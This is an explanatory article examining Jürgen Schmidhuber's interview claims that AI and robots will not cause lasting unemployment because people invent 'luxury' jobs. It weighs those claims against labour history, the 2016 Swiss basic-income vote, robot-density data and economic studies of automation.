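# Jürgen Schmidhuber on jobs, automation and "Homo ludens" in an AI economy

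## Who Schmidhuber is and what he has said about jobs

Jürgen Schmidhuber (born 1963 in Munich) is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple linked units that learn by strengthening some links and weakening others. Since at least 2017 he has also argued, mostly in interviews, that robots and AI will not leave people jobless for long. He says that machines have taken over whole kinds of work before, and that people then found other ways to earn money. He calls these people "Homo ludens", Latin for "the playing human". He expects people to keep inventing paid jobs, most of which the species could survive without, rather than live a life of leisure.

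Schmidhuber is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of neural network that he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. It handles sequences such as speech or text, and can store information from early in a sequence for use much later. Google began using LSTM networks for speech recognition on Android phones in 2015, he says in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. In 1995 he became director of IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. According to The Nomad Magazine's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he later also became director of the AI Initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. KAUST's biography, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, says his main goal since the age of about 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire.

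People fear what economists call technological unemployment, joblessness caused by machines replacing labour faster than people find new uses for it. Hardly anyone disputes that machines eliminate particular jobs, but people disagree about whether enough new ones appear in time.

Schmidhuber's usual evidence is the unemployment rate, which is the share of the labour force that has no work and is looking for it. People who stop looking are no longer counted in the labour force, so the rate can understate job losses. In a town of 1,000 adults where 600 work, 30 are looking for work and 370 do neither, the unemployment rate is 30 out of 630, or 4.8%. If machines then replace 100 of the workers and all of them look for new jobs, the rate rises to 20.6%. If none of them look, it rises only to 5.7%.

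### The interviews up to 2019

In March 2015, two years before the first of his statements on jobs discussed here, Schmidhuber answered questions from Reddit users. One asked where machine learning would be in 5, 10 and 20 years. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* reprints his reply. He predicted that computers in 2035 would be more than 10,000 times faster than those of 2015 at the same price, and that this would change society in innumerable ways, but he wrote of those changes, "I have no idea what is going to happen." He was not discussing employment, but the admission is consistent with his later argument that there will be new jobs, because he has never claimed to know what they will be.

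In April 2017 an interviewer for Deutsche Telekom suggested to Schmidhuber that robots do not tire or complain and make better employees, perhaps even better bosses. Schmidhuber said he was not worried, but he gave no argument about jobs. He said that he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him, that he considered this the natural next step for mankind, and that people should be delighted to take part in it.

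Schmidhuber made that argument the same year in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by Philipp Gerbert, a senior partner at the consulting firm. Gerbert asked about fears that people could not adapt to such fast changes. Without addressing the speed of change, Schmidhuber replied that predictions of job losses through robots were old and that countries with many robots had low unemployment. He added that he had pointed out as early as the 1980s that it is easy to name the jobs that will vanish but hard to foresee the new ones.

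Schmidhuber's remark about the 1980s is his own recollection, three decades on, and he named no text or talk from that time. He told Fridman much the same a year later, again from memory. His first publications, from 1987, were about programs that learn and improve themselves. He may well have said it in the 1980s, but his recollection is not enough to count it as a dated forecast that later came true.

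In December 2017, the Indian newspaper The Hindu asked Schmidhuber about AI's potential to destroy jobs in the interview *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. He repeated the point about robot-rich countries and gave examples of work that nobody had foreseen, making money as a YouTube blogger and selling apps. He conceded that some of these people earn a lot and some do not. He also said that societies must find ways to adjust, and mentioned the Swiss referendum on a basic income, a regular payment to every resident. The newspaper introduces the interview as explaining why the fear of job loss is "unfounded", which is a stronger claim than any in his answer.

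The fullest early version comes from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an hour-long conversation from December 2018 that was part of an MIT course on artificial general intelligence. Before they discussed employment, Fridman asked what excited him most about the next few years, and Schmidhuber described a robot that learns the way a child does. He would tell it that they were going to assemble a smartphone, show it how with the plastic and the screwdriver, and correct it as it went. Without a data glove or a teacher specifying the right signal for each motor, the robot would watch and listen, work out how its limbs differ from his, and try to imitate him. It would then find faster ways of doing the job on its own. At that point he would switch off the learning, "make a million copies and sell it."

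He said this was not yet possible, but that one could already see how to get there, and that once it worked cheaply it would affect almost all of production. He contrasted it with the AI of the day, which recognised patterns on smartphones and helped companies sell advertising, and which he estimated at one or two percent of the world economy. The forecast is so far-reaching for workers because a robot that has mastered a trade can be copied and sold, whereas training a human apprentice adds only one worker.

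Fridman then asked whether job losses worried him. Schmidhuber agreed that the old predictions about industrial robots were right "in a sense", since a car factory that once employed hundreds of assemblers now had hundreds of robots and perhaps three people watching them. But he said new jobs had appeared. He added the long decline of farm work to his earlier examples of the robot countries and the YouTube bloggers. He also cited Homo ludens, who "doesn't want to be unemployed" and therefore keeps inventing jobs, most of which involve dealing with other people. A few minutes later he said he would be surprised if AIs did not become better problem solvers than humans in almost every important way within a few decades.

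Schmidhuber expects AI to succeed and still expects people to have paid work. This claim is much bolder than the common reassurance that jobs are safe because AI will fall short, and it needs more support.

Around early 2019 he discussed the same ideas on a business radio show, in Dr. Diane Hamilton's *Breaking Down Artificial Intelligence with Jürgen Schmidhuber*. He used "luxury jobs" to mean work that has a market but that survival does not depend on, and told Hamilton that both of them had one. Hamilton challenged him more than the others had, saying that automation was now moving much faster and might hit the entire trucking industry. "Yes and no," Schmidhuber replied. He thought it unlikely that truckers would all become video bloggers, but said that farmers had not simply turned into factory hands either, and that "somehow" many nations had adapted. He expected robots to do almost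 all of the hard work and was glad of it in some cases, such as night shifts in Bangladeshi T-shirt factories under what he called almost slave-like conditions. He was not worried about joblessness "in the long run", but admitted that the details of the transition "are not obvious". That is probably his most careful wording of the claim, because it allows for truckers faring badly for a decade or two.

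These are all short spoken answers, and the transcripts contain errors. In the version printed in The Hindu, "hundreds of millions of workers" lost their jobs to robots at Volkswagen and other firms, but he must have meant far fewer. In Dr. Diane Hamilton's transcript, the playing man becomes "the plain man" in a pull quote, and robots per million capita becomes "a million capital". In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Elon Musk appears as "Gila Musk". The argument is still clear and nearly the same each time, but individual numbers are less reliable. He told Fridman that the necessary jobs occupy less than 10% of the population, but told Hamilton that they make up less than 10% of the economy, which is a different quantity.

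### Since ChatGPT

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought large language models to a mass public. Two years later Schmidhuber took audience questions at an event of the Spanish bank BBVA, and a twelve-year-old called Diego asked how AI would affect employment in the next few years and what he should study. In his reply, in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), he first drew a distinction absent from the earlier interviews. He said that "AI behind the screen" works well and can already help greatly with desk jobs, for instance by summarising ten documents, but that AI in the physical world does not work well at all. No robot, he said, can do with a football what a twelve-year-old boy can, or come to a house and repair the wiring. He guessed that the pay of electricians and other manual workers would come to reflect this. He advised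 Diego to still learn mathematics, physics and how to write a summary, but not to neglect his hands, and to look for a school that does not keep cancelling its sports lessons.

He then repeated his familiar argument almost point for point, citing the car factories, the countries with many robots and little unemployment, the video bloggers and the luxury jobs. He added that in the long run robots will learn to do everything that only humans can do now, leaving people with work that consists of interacting with other people.

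The table sets out which elements each of his answers on jobs contained.

| Interview | Robot-rich countries with low unemployment | Decline of farm work | New jobs hard to foresee | Homo ludens | Basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2017 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| The Hindu, December 2017 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, December 2018 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
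| Dr. Diane Hamilton, about early 2019 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Schmidhuber at BBVA, November 2024 | yes | no | yes | the idea, without the name | no |

ChatGPT changed the order of events, but not Schmidhuber's conclusion or the evidence he gives for it. In 2018 he expected the great wave to arrive through factory robots, with screen-based AI as a modest prelude. By 2024 screen-based AI had reached office work while robots still lagged, so his practical advice was close to the opposite of what a school leaver would have taken from the 2018 forecast.

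There is also a tension within the 2024 talk. Schmidhuber said that the present upheaval is "not just another industrial revolution" and compared it to the emergence of life 3.5 billion years ago. Yet his evidence that people will keep their jobs was the industrial robot of forty years ago, which he described as not very clever. He did not explain why the effect of those robots on jobs should be a guide to what will happen now.

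"Homo ludens" also comes up in a further conversation with Schmidhuber, which *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a podcast about AI research, released on 16 January 2025, according to getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025). The episode description on VoiceRank, a podcast site, lists a chapter on the role of humans in a world dominated by artificial general intelligence and "the concept of Homo Ludens". It also describes the episode as the previously unreleased second part of an older interview, so he made the remarks some time before the release.

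In July 2026 Schmidhuber spent an hour on the *Big Technology Podcast*. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, did not ask about employment, but he read out a forecast, which he dated to 2017, that robots would learn by show and tell to assemble smartphones and make T-shirts. He asked how far off that was. According to StationLM's transcript, *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), Schmidhuber answered that it was getting closer but that robot bodies were holding it back. By his count, computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, whereas walking robots have improved by maybe a factor of three in 25 years. He recalled a baby-like robot from about twenty years ago that could invent its own experiments, but after three of them a tendon in a finger broke and a technician had to fix it. He had co-founded NNAISENSE in 2014 to build AI for the physical world, and now thought the company had probably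 been too ambitious for its time. He said robots still could not do the work of a plumber or an electrician.

Kantrowitz also asked who would capture most of the value from AI. Schmidhuber said that in the long run it would be "the little guy", because in ten years the same computing power would cost 1% of today's price and people would run their own AIs on small computers at home. He was predicting cheaper goods, and did not say how the little guy would earn a living.

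Schmidhuber is himself working to make AI better at physical tasks. In *The Next Frontier* (2026), the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced on 24 September that he was joining as Chief Scientific Advisor while keeping his existing posts. The company wants to build AI that can predict the physical consequences of actions before a machine carries them out, with industrial manufacturing as a main use. If it succeeds, the manual skills he recommended to Diego will protect a worker for less time, and his argument that employment will last will depend more on the jobs that people invent for one another.

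## The "Homo ludens" argument and the objections to it

Schmidhuber explained his reasoning most fully to the Lex Fridman Podcast and to Dr. Diane Hamilton. Put together, his answers give an argument in five steps:

1. Only a few jobs are existentially necessary, meaning that the survival of the species depends on them. His examples are farming, building houses and heating them.
2. Most people who work today therefore already have luxury jobs.
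3. People keep inventing such jobs because they do not want to be jobless, and they take the new jobs very seriously.
4. Most of the newly invented jobs consist of interacting with other people in new ways.
5. Robots can therefore take over almost all of the hard work without leaving people jobless in the long run.

For the fourth step, he pointed to video bloggers and to people who spend hours a day posting on Facebook to collect "likes". He told Hamilton that likes were a new type of currency and that collecting them was hard work.

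The category of "luxury" jobs is very wide. It includes Schmidhuber's own job and Hamilton's, and probably a dentist's or a judge's, since the only test is whether the species would survive without the job.

The first two steps are a good answer to the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so every job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. In *Will we ever run out of new jobs?*, Kohler illustrates the fallacy with the family name "Köhler", which is German for a charcoal burner. That trade declined when industry switched to mined coal, and Kohler is glad to be doing something else. If people stopped working once they had food and shelter, most work would have ended long ago.

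The fifth step does not follow from the other four alone, though. Enough customers must also be willing and able to pay for the invented jobs, and machines must not do those jobs better or more cheaply. For most of history, the second condition held for luxury jobs because no machine could teach a class or host a talk show.

Collecting likes is also not the same as having a job. Schmidhuber told Hamilton that the new ways of interacting are "sometimes even lucrative", which suggests that many people work hard at them without pay. Someone who posts for six hours a day and earns no money is playing, and still needs an income.

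### Paid and unpaid play

The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga (1949) gave play a much stricter meaning in *Homo Ludens*, the English edition of a 1938 book. In his account, play is voluntary, never a task, and done in free time. "Play to order is no longer play," he wrote. It has its own place and duration and strict rules, and the players feel tension about whether they will succeed. He also required that play have no connection with material interest and bring no profit.

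Schmidhuber's players don't meet that last condition, since they make money or try to. He did not mention Huizinga in his answers on jobs to Fridman or Hamilton, and may have borrowed only the phrase. But the two men agree on some things. Huizinga called play superfluous and placed it above the biological business of feeding, reproducing and staying alive, which is close to Schmidhuber's point that the species could do without most jobs. Huizinga also thought people can play in complete earnest, as chess players and footballers do, and that commerce, craft and science are all rooted in play.

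The disagreement about money is important because a person can depend on a job that is a luxury for the species. A video blogger with rent to pay has to carry on when the work gets boring, unlike a teenager who films jokes for friends.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) that a pointless office job is not a game as long as people depend on it for money. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary triumph over unnecessary obstacles, and adds that a game must serve no higher purpose. Even if the tasks are trivial, having the job matters, because a person without one will probably end up poor and looked down on.

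Danaher would like to end that dependence. He argues that paid work gives employers too much power over people, is increasingly insecure, and takes over people's time and thoughts. He would let machines do it while people lived a "ludic life" of games, friends and family. In an argument about skill, he says that a furniture maker who has to sell tables may need to sacrifice quality for speed, while one who doesn't can concentrate on making a good table. Since machines already make tables more efficiently, he considers making them by hand almost a game, and says that only the pay stops it from being one.

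The furniture maker example supports Schmidhuber's view equally well, because some customers still pay for a handmade table when they could buy a cheaper factory-made one. Schmidhuber predicts that people will keep selling goods and services to each other, while Danaher hopes they will be able to stop.

Danaher asks his readers to grant that automation can hasten the end of work, then argues about whether that would be good. He admits that people might compete for fame and status in their games, much as Schmidhuber's bloggers already compete for likes. He also says that a life of play depends on a basic income or something like it, because the players would otherwise starve.

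### Play as curiosity

Earlier in the same interview, Schmidhuber gave Dr. Diane Hamilton a different explanation of play in babies. It comes from his work on artificial curiosity, a way of making a machine explore without being told what to look for. One neural network, the controller, chooses actions, and another, the model, predicts what will happen next. In his first version, from 1990, the controller's reward was proportional to the model's errors, so it favored actions whose results the model could not yet predict well.

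He also described the reward as a measure of learning progress. If the model's error is E₁ before an experience and E₂ after learning from it, the reward is E₁ − E₂. For example, a baby who pushes a book off a table learns how books fall and what noises parents make when they pick them up. If the baby's error drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3. Once the baby can predict the whole scene, it gets no more reward and tries something else. Rewarding progress avoids a problem with rewarding errors, where a robot could sit in front of random television static forever, always wrong and never learning.

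He did not connect this with jobs in the interview. He said people invent jobs because they do not want to be jobless, so the argument that curious people get bored with old occupations and invent new ones would not be his. By his account, curiosity would also give people no advantage over machines, because the same principle drives both humans and his robots.

### Why AIs might take the new jobs too

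Running a video channel involves problems such as finding a subject, holding viewers' attention and answering their comments. Schmidhuber expects AI to become a better problem solver than people in almost every important way. Such an AI would presumably be good at all of these tasks, and might also be better than people at thinking up new kinds of work. His point that new jobs are hard to foresee does not answer this objection, because we cannot know that machines will be unable to do jobs we have not foreseen.

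People who worry about automation often compare workers with horses. Kohler quotes a version by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which two horses look at an early car in 1900. One is worried, and the other replies that steam engines and trains only led to more and better jobs for horses, so new jobs will surely appear again. Those jobs did not appear, and the US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

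The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whom Kohler also quotes, reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. Kohler thinks people will keep this advantage only as long as they learn new tasks faster than machines do. That depends on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Once a machine matches people's fluid intelligence and costs no more than they do, it can take over a new task as soon as someone invents it. Kohler considered the language models of the time weak at this, but models have since become much better at reasoning.

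Kohler also describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that ranks all tasks by how much computation they need. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computation first. Initially this raises productivity, and wages rise in the tasks that machines cannot yet do. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can get, machines eventually do all of them, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, falls steeply as that point approaches. Workers could therefore be paid well for years in an economy that was moving towards full automation. Low unemployment in countries with many robots is consistent with both Schmidhuber's forecast and the early years of Korinek and Suh's model.

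Even in that economy people might find something to do, but they might not be able to live on it. Suppose an AI can produce an hour-long talk show for $5, and a person needs ten hours to make one as good. A station that cares only about the show will pay that person no more than $5, or 50 cents an hour. If the audience wants a human host, and the station will pay $200 extra for one, the rate rises to $20.50 an hour. Nearly all of the host's pay then comes from the audience's preference for a human.

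### Whether people prefer people

That preference is the best reply available to Schmidhuber, who did not explain why an AI could not do the interacting in the jobs he foresees. Another of his beliefs offers a possible reason. He told BCG that most politicians are interested in other politicians, most reporters in other reporters and most frogs in other frogs. He told The Hindu that beings matter to each other when they share goals, whether they compete or collaborate, and that this is why a person's worst enemy and best friend are both human.

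He used this to argue that superintelligent AIs will mostly care about other AIs and leave humans alone. He did not apply it to jobs in those interviews, so doing so is an inference. But if he is right about frogs and politicians, people should also care most about people, and some should be willing to pay for a human singer, teacher or host even when a machine is technically better. People still follow human chess champions, for example, although computers have long played better than any human.

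It also exposes a weakness in the comparison with horses. Horses were never customers, so they lost their work once their owners preferred cars. People are both workers and customers, so if they want human company enough, they can keep each other employed even when machines are better at everything else.

But this protects only some luxury jobs. Dentists and customer service workers both deal with people, but a patient with toothache wants the pain to stop and a caller asking for a refund wants the money, so either might happily accept a machine.

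AI may also weaken the preference itself. Companies sell chatbots as friends and romantic partners, and software can produce songs, videos and virtual presenters. Schmidhuber told Dr. Diane Hamilton that companies can sell only AI that people like, which creates "immense commercial pressure towards good AI." He was explaining why AI will probably not turn against people, but the same pressure should also make AI a better companion. And if people find others interesting because they share goals, a companion that exists only to please its user may seem more interesting than most humans.

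The popularity of AI companions would not by itself prove Schmidhuber wrong, because time with a chatbot may replace time spent alone or with a friend, which was not paid work. It would count against him if people cancelled their singing lessons or stopped paying human video bloggers because they preferred the AI. AI-made entertainment could also take work from people without anyone preferring it, if listeners could not tell who had made a song or did not care. Live concerts are safer from this than background music in shops, because the audience can see who is performing.

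More people may also compete for these jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that AI threatens manual trades as well as office work, because companies collect more data as they deploy more robots. Schmidhuber agrees that robots will eventually do manual work. Former electricians would then compete with former office workers for the same jobs, and pay would fall unless demand for human company grew as fast as the number of applicants.

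### Who would pay

The third step of the argument explains why people look for work, but not why anyone would pay them for it. Truckers want jobs as much as anyone else does, but Schmidhuber conceded that they will probably not all become video bloggers. The new jobs may go to other people or to the truckers' children, which would do little to help a 55-year-old trucker.

The ethicist Peter G. Kirchschlaeger asks in the University of Lucerne's *Between 50 and 70 percent of today's schoolchildren* (2025) who will still be willing to pay for human labour, even if machines cannot match its quality. A worse product often outsells a better one because it is much cheaper. Kirchschlaeger's forecast that more than half of today's schoolchildren will have no job is far more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, but Schmidhuber has not answered his question about who will pay.

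Customers must also have money. Imagine a town where ten people own robots that grow all the food, and the other 90 perform for a living. The performers can pay each other for shows, but each also spends $50 a week on food, so $4,500 a week goes to the owners. Unless that money comes back, the performers will run out. It could come back if the owners each spent $450 a week on shows, if the performers owned some of the robots, or if the town taxed the owners and paid everyone a basic income.

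Cheap robots would make this easier. If food cost each performer $5 a week, the owners would need to spend only $45 each. The home AIs that Schmidhuber predicts for "the little guy" would also help if they earned their owners money. However, owning a cheap computer is not the same as owning a farm or a factory.

### Basic income and the Swiss vote

Schmidhuber told The Hindu that the Swiss referendum on a basic income had failed but "still got 30% of the vote." He said the share could be 55% in another 20 years.

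His figure was too high. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 601* (2016) gives the result as 23.1% in favour and 76.9% against, on a turnout of 46.95%. The 568,660 people who voted in favour were about 11% of eligible voters. Support passed 30% in only four cantons, Basel-Stadt, Geneva, Jura and Neuchâtel. In Ticino, where Schmidhuber's institute is, it was 21.9%. Every canton rejected the proposal, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016* (2016). He may have been remembering the polls, which had put support between 20% and 30%, according to Swissinfo's *Basic income plan clearly rejected by Swiss voters*.

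The proposal left the amount of the payment and its funding to parliament. According to the Swiss federal government's *"Unconditional basic income" popular initiative*, the government and parliament objected that it would require large cuts or tax rises and that fewer people might choose to work. The second objection is weaker if Schmidhuber is right that people do not want to be jobless. Danaher cites reviews of basic income experiments in which recipients did not become idle. But jobs were still available during those experiments, so they cannot show whether people would invent new jobs if the old ones disappeared.

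Support for a basic income may still grow, as Schmidhuber suggested, but it would have to rise by 32 percentage points to reach his 55%, rather than the 25 points he thought would be enough. A second attempt never reached a vote. According to Heidelberger (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, its organisers began collecting signatures in September 2021, this time with a plan to tax the financial sector and technology companies. They gave up in January 2023 with 65,000 signatures, about half the number they thought they needed, allowing for invalid ones. They blamed a lack of media interest, and supporters turned to planned projects in individual towns and cities.

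## What labour history and studies of industrial robots show

When Dr. Diane Hamilton asked Schmidhuber about job losses, he answered that "it's always good to look at the past". He supports his case with a few figures on farming, necessary work, robots and unemployment. Most of them are roughly right, but the robot figures are too weak to support the conclusion he draws from them.

### The decline of farm work

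Schmidhuber says 60% of people worked in agriculture 200 years ago and perhaps 1.5% do now. The first figure fits Germany, where economic historians put the share at about 60% around 1800. It is too low for the United States, where Stanley Lebergott's estimates in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966) imply 79% in 1820. It is much too high for Britain, where Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), estimated 28% for 1821.

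The second figure is about right for Germany and the United States today, but not for every country he often cites. *취업자 4개월 연속 10만명대 증가…청년 취업자 48개월째·40대 8개월째 감소* (김, 2026) reports that South Korean farming, forestry and fishing lost 101,000 workers, or 6.9%, in the year to October 2026. That leaves about 1.36 million people, just under 5% of everyone in work.

He is also right that this decline did not leave most people idle. His figure of 5% unemployment in many Western countries matches the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Unemployment rates updated September 2026* (2026) gives 4.9% for July, close to the record low of 4.8%. But the rate was 6.1% in the European Union and above 10% in Spain and Finland.

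The farming example is less reassuring about speed. Farming's share of the workforce fell from 60% to 1.5% over 200 years, or about 0.29 percentage points a year. If AI eliminated 20% of all jobs in ten years, a hypothetical figure and not a forecast, the rate would be 2 points a year, almost seven times as fast. In a workforce of 10 million, that means 200,000 people a year instead of 29,000.

Retirement makes the difference even larger. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. When farming employed 60% of the workforce, retirement could remove 1.5 points a year, so farming could shrink by 0.3 points without any farmer changing jobs if enough farmers' children did something else. In the AI illustration, the threatened jobs employ 20% of the workforce, and retirement removes only 0.5 points in the first year. The workers who make up the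 other 1.5 points need new jobs in mid-career.

Some shifts were much faster than the 200-year average, and one of them helps Schmidhuber's case. In South Korea's official labour force surveys, the share of workers in farming, forestry and fishing fell from 63% in 1963 to 18% in 1990. That is about 1.7 percentage points a year, nearly as fast as in the illustration, and unemployment fell from about 8% to about 2.5% over the same period. But Korean farm workers were mostly moving to factories that were hiring and paid better, so they were in a better position than workers whose jobs disappear before new ones have been invented.

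Having a job also did not guarantee a share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculated in *Engels' Pause* that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Workers did much better afterwards, but this period of slow wage growth lasted longer than most careers.

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But ten years later, the former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. This is very close to what Schmidhuber conceded about truckers, and it suggests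 that he can be right about long-run employment while many of the people directly affected never recover.

### How much work is necessary

Schmidhuber's figure of less than 10% for existentially necessary work can be checked against both the workforce and the economy. The table shows approximate shares of US employment for his three examples, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey for 2023, and adds some kinds of work he left out.

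| Kind of work | Share of US employment |
|---|---|
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 1.5% |
| Construction | 7.5% |
| Electricity, gas and water supply | 1% |
| **His examples together** | **10%** |
| Food processing | 1% |
| Transport and warehousing | 5% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 0.5% |
| Health care | 11.5% |
| **All of these together** | **28%** |

So his figure is about right for his own narrow list, especially since construction includes offices and casinos as well as houses. It is also about right as a share of US output, of which the same three industries produce about 7%. But people in modern cities would starve without lorries, and many people would die without hospitals. Adding these industries nearly triples the share of employment and raises the share of output to about a fifth.

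Even the longer list is debatable, because it includes lorry drivers who deliver toys and surgeons who do facelifts but leaves out the teachers who train future doctors. Still, on any reasonable count, most people have jobs that the species could survive without, and that is enough for Schmidhuber's argument.

The wider definition matters more for his prediction about new jobs. South Korea had 139,000 more people in work in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's job growth stays in 100,000 range for 4th month in October* (2026). Health and social welfare added 249,000 jobs, while hotels and restaurants lost 137,000. Care jobs consist largely of dealing with other people, as he predicts, but looking after the old and sick is not a luxury. Part of the growth that looks like Homo ludens inventing jobs comes from an ageing population's need for more nurses.

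### Robots and unemployment by country

In 2017 Schmidhuber told BCG that Japan, Germany, South Korea and Switzerland had many robots per inhabitant, and he has named the same countries since. The usual measure, robot density, is slightly different. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe Asia and Americas* defines it as the number of working industrial robots relative to the number of employees, typically per 10,000 people in manufacturing. A country with few factory workers can therefore have a high robot density with few robots, as Singapore does.

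The federation's figures for 2025 appear in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* and, for Sweden, Denmark and Finland, in Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The figure for Switzerland is from 2024. The unemployment rates come from a chart by the bank MUFG, *Labor Market Stability Across Most OECD Member States* (2025), which gives comparable rates for the countries.

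| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | Unemployment rate, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 2.5% |
| Germany | 469 | 3.9% |
| Japan | 452 | 2.6% |
| Sweden | 392 | 8.7% |
| Denmark | 352 | 6.1% |
| United States | 323 | 4.3% |
| Switzerland | 294 | 4.7% |
| Canada | 242 | 7.1% |
| Finland | 183 | 9.6% |
| Mexico | 64 | 2.7% |

All four of his countries have far more robots than the world average of 152, and all four had unemployment rates below the OECD average of 5.0%, although Switzerland's was only just below it. Newer figures for Japan fit his argument even better. Its unemployment rate was 2.4% in October 2026, with 119 job openings for every 100 jobseekers, according to Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026).

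But he left out Sweden and Denmark, which have more robots than Switzerland and higher unemployment. Denmark's unemployment rate rose again in January 2026, according to the OECD's *Unemployment rates updated March 2026* (2026). Mexico has few robots and one of the lowest unemployment rates in the OECD. Ten countries are too few to establish a pattern in either direction, but they do show that his four are a selective sample.

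The density figures are also somewhat unreliable. The International Federation of Robotics gave South Korea 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees for 2024, so the new figure of 1,066 is a surprisingly large drop. I would not conclude much from it, because a revised count of factory workers can change the ratio even if the number of robots stays the same.

Even a perfect correlation between robot use and low unemployment would not show that robots are harmless, because a shortage of workers can lead firms to buy robots. A factory owner who cannot find welders may buy a welding robot without putting anyone out of work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022), in *Demographics and Automation*, found that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more robots, and that ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in adoption between countries. Japan, Germany and South Korea are all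 ageing quickly, so a shortage of workers may explain both their many robots and their low unemployment.

Exports also complicate the comparison. Japan, Germany and South Korea sell cars and machinery worldwide, so when robots make their factories more competitive, some of the lost jobs may be in other countries. Labour policy also affects unemployment figures. In a slump, the German government pays part of the wages of employees on shorter hours, so they aren't counted as unemployed.

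Unemployment can stay low even when a country loses many jobs. In an extreme case, Switzerland lost roughly a tenth of its jobs in the recession of the mid-1970s, yet its unemployment rate stayed below 1%. Many of those who lost their jobs were foreign workers who had to go home, and others stopped looking for work.

South Korea shows a milder version today. Its unadjusted unemployment rate was only 2.0% in October 2026, but a broader official measure, which also counts people who want more hours or who want a job but aren't actively looking, was 7.3%, as 김 reported. Among people aged 15 to 29 it was 15.1%. Seasonally adjusted, the number of people in work fell by 50,000 in a month and the number of unemployed by 29,000. Economists attributed the lower rate largely to people leaving the labour market, according to Eastmoney's *韩国失业率创三年多新低 但就业市场并未实质改善* (2026).

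Young Koreans have fared worst. The number in work has fallen for 48 months in a row, and the share in the labour force fell by 2.3 points to 47.2% in the year to May, according to The Korea Times' *Economically active youths down in May amid job market uncertainties* (2026). A shrinking young population explains much of the fall in numbers, but not the fall in the share. This doesn't prove that robots are the cause, and the share of all Koreans aged 15 to 64 in work was the highest for any October since records began in 1989. In Japan, the share of working-age people with jobs has been above 80% since the second quarter of 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *OECD jobs data holds steady, but youth unemployment is quietly rising* (2026), so the low unemployment rate there isn't hiding large numbers of people who have given up looking for work.

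### Studies that isolate the effect of robots

To measure how robots affect employment, economists need to compare places or industries that received different numbers of robots for reasons unrelated to their local job markets. The best-known attempt, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), covers 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007.

Acemoglu and Restrepo first worked out how exposed each area was to robots, given the industries it already had. Suppose two towns have 10,000 workers each, but one has 2,000 car workers and the other has 200. If carmakers install ten robots for every 1,000 car workers, the first town can expect 20 robots and the second two. They used the spread of robots in European industries to predict the spread in American ones, so that a local slump or boom that influenced an American factory's decision to buy robots would not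 distort the result.

One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of adults in work by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, compared with areas less exposed to robots. The national effect was smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods. The United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, so the net loss was around 400,000 jobs, or only about 0.3% of American employment, after counting new jobs that appeared in the same areas.

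In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated the effect of robots using differences in how many of each industry's tasks robots could do, such as lifting and handling objects. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity and did not significantly reduce total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Later researchers found that these results depend heavily on including industries that hardly use robots, so they are weaker evidence than they first seemed.

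The German evidence is the most favourable to Schmidhuber. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and colleagues studied German local labour markets and individual workers' employment records from 1994 to 2014. They found that robots had no effect on total employment. Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, but business services added about as many. In an earlier version, *German Robots* (2017), the same team estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or 275,000 in total.

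Workers who already had factory jobs were no more likely to lose them, and many moved to a different occupation at the same employer. Instead, firms hired fewer young people. In the German regions with more robots, productivity rose but the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, fell.

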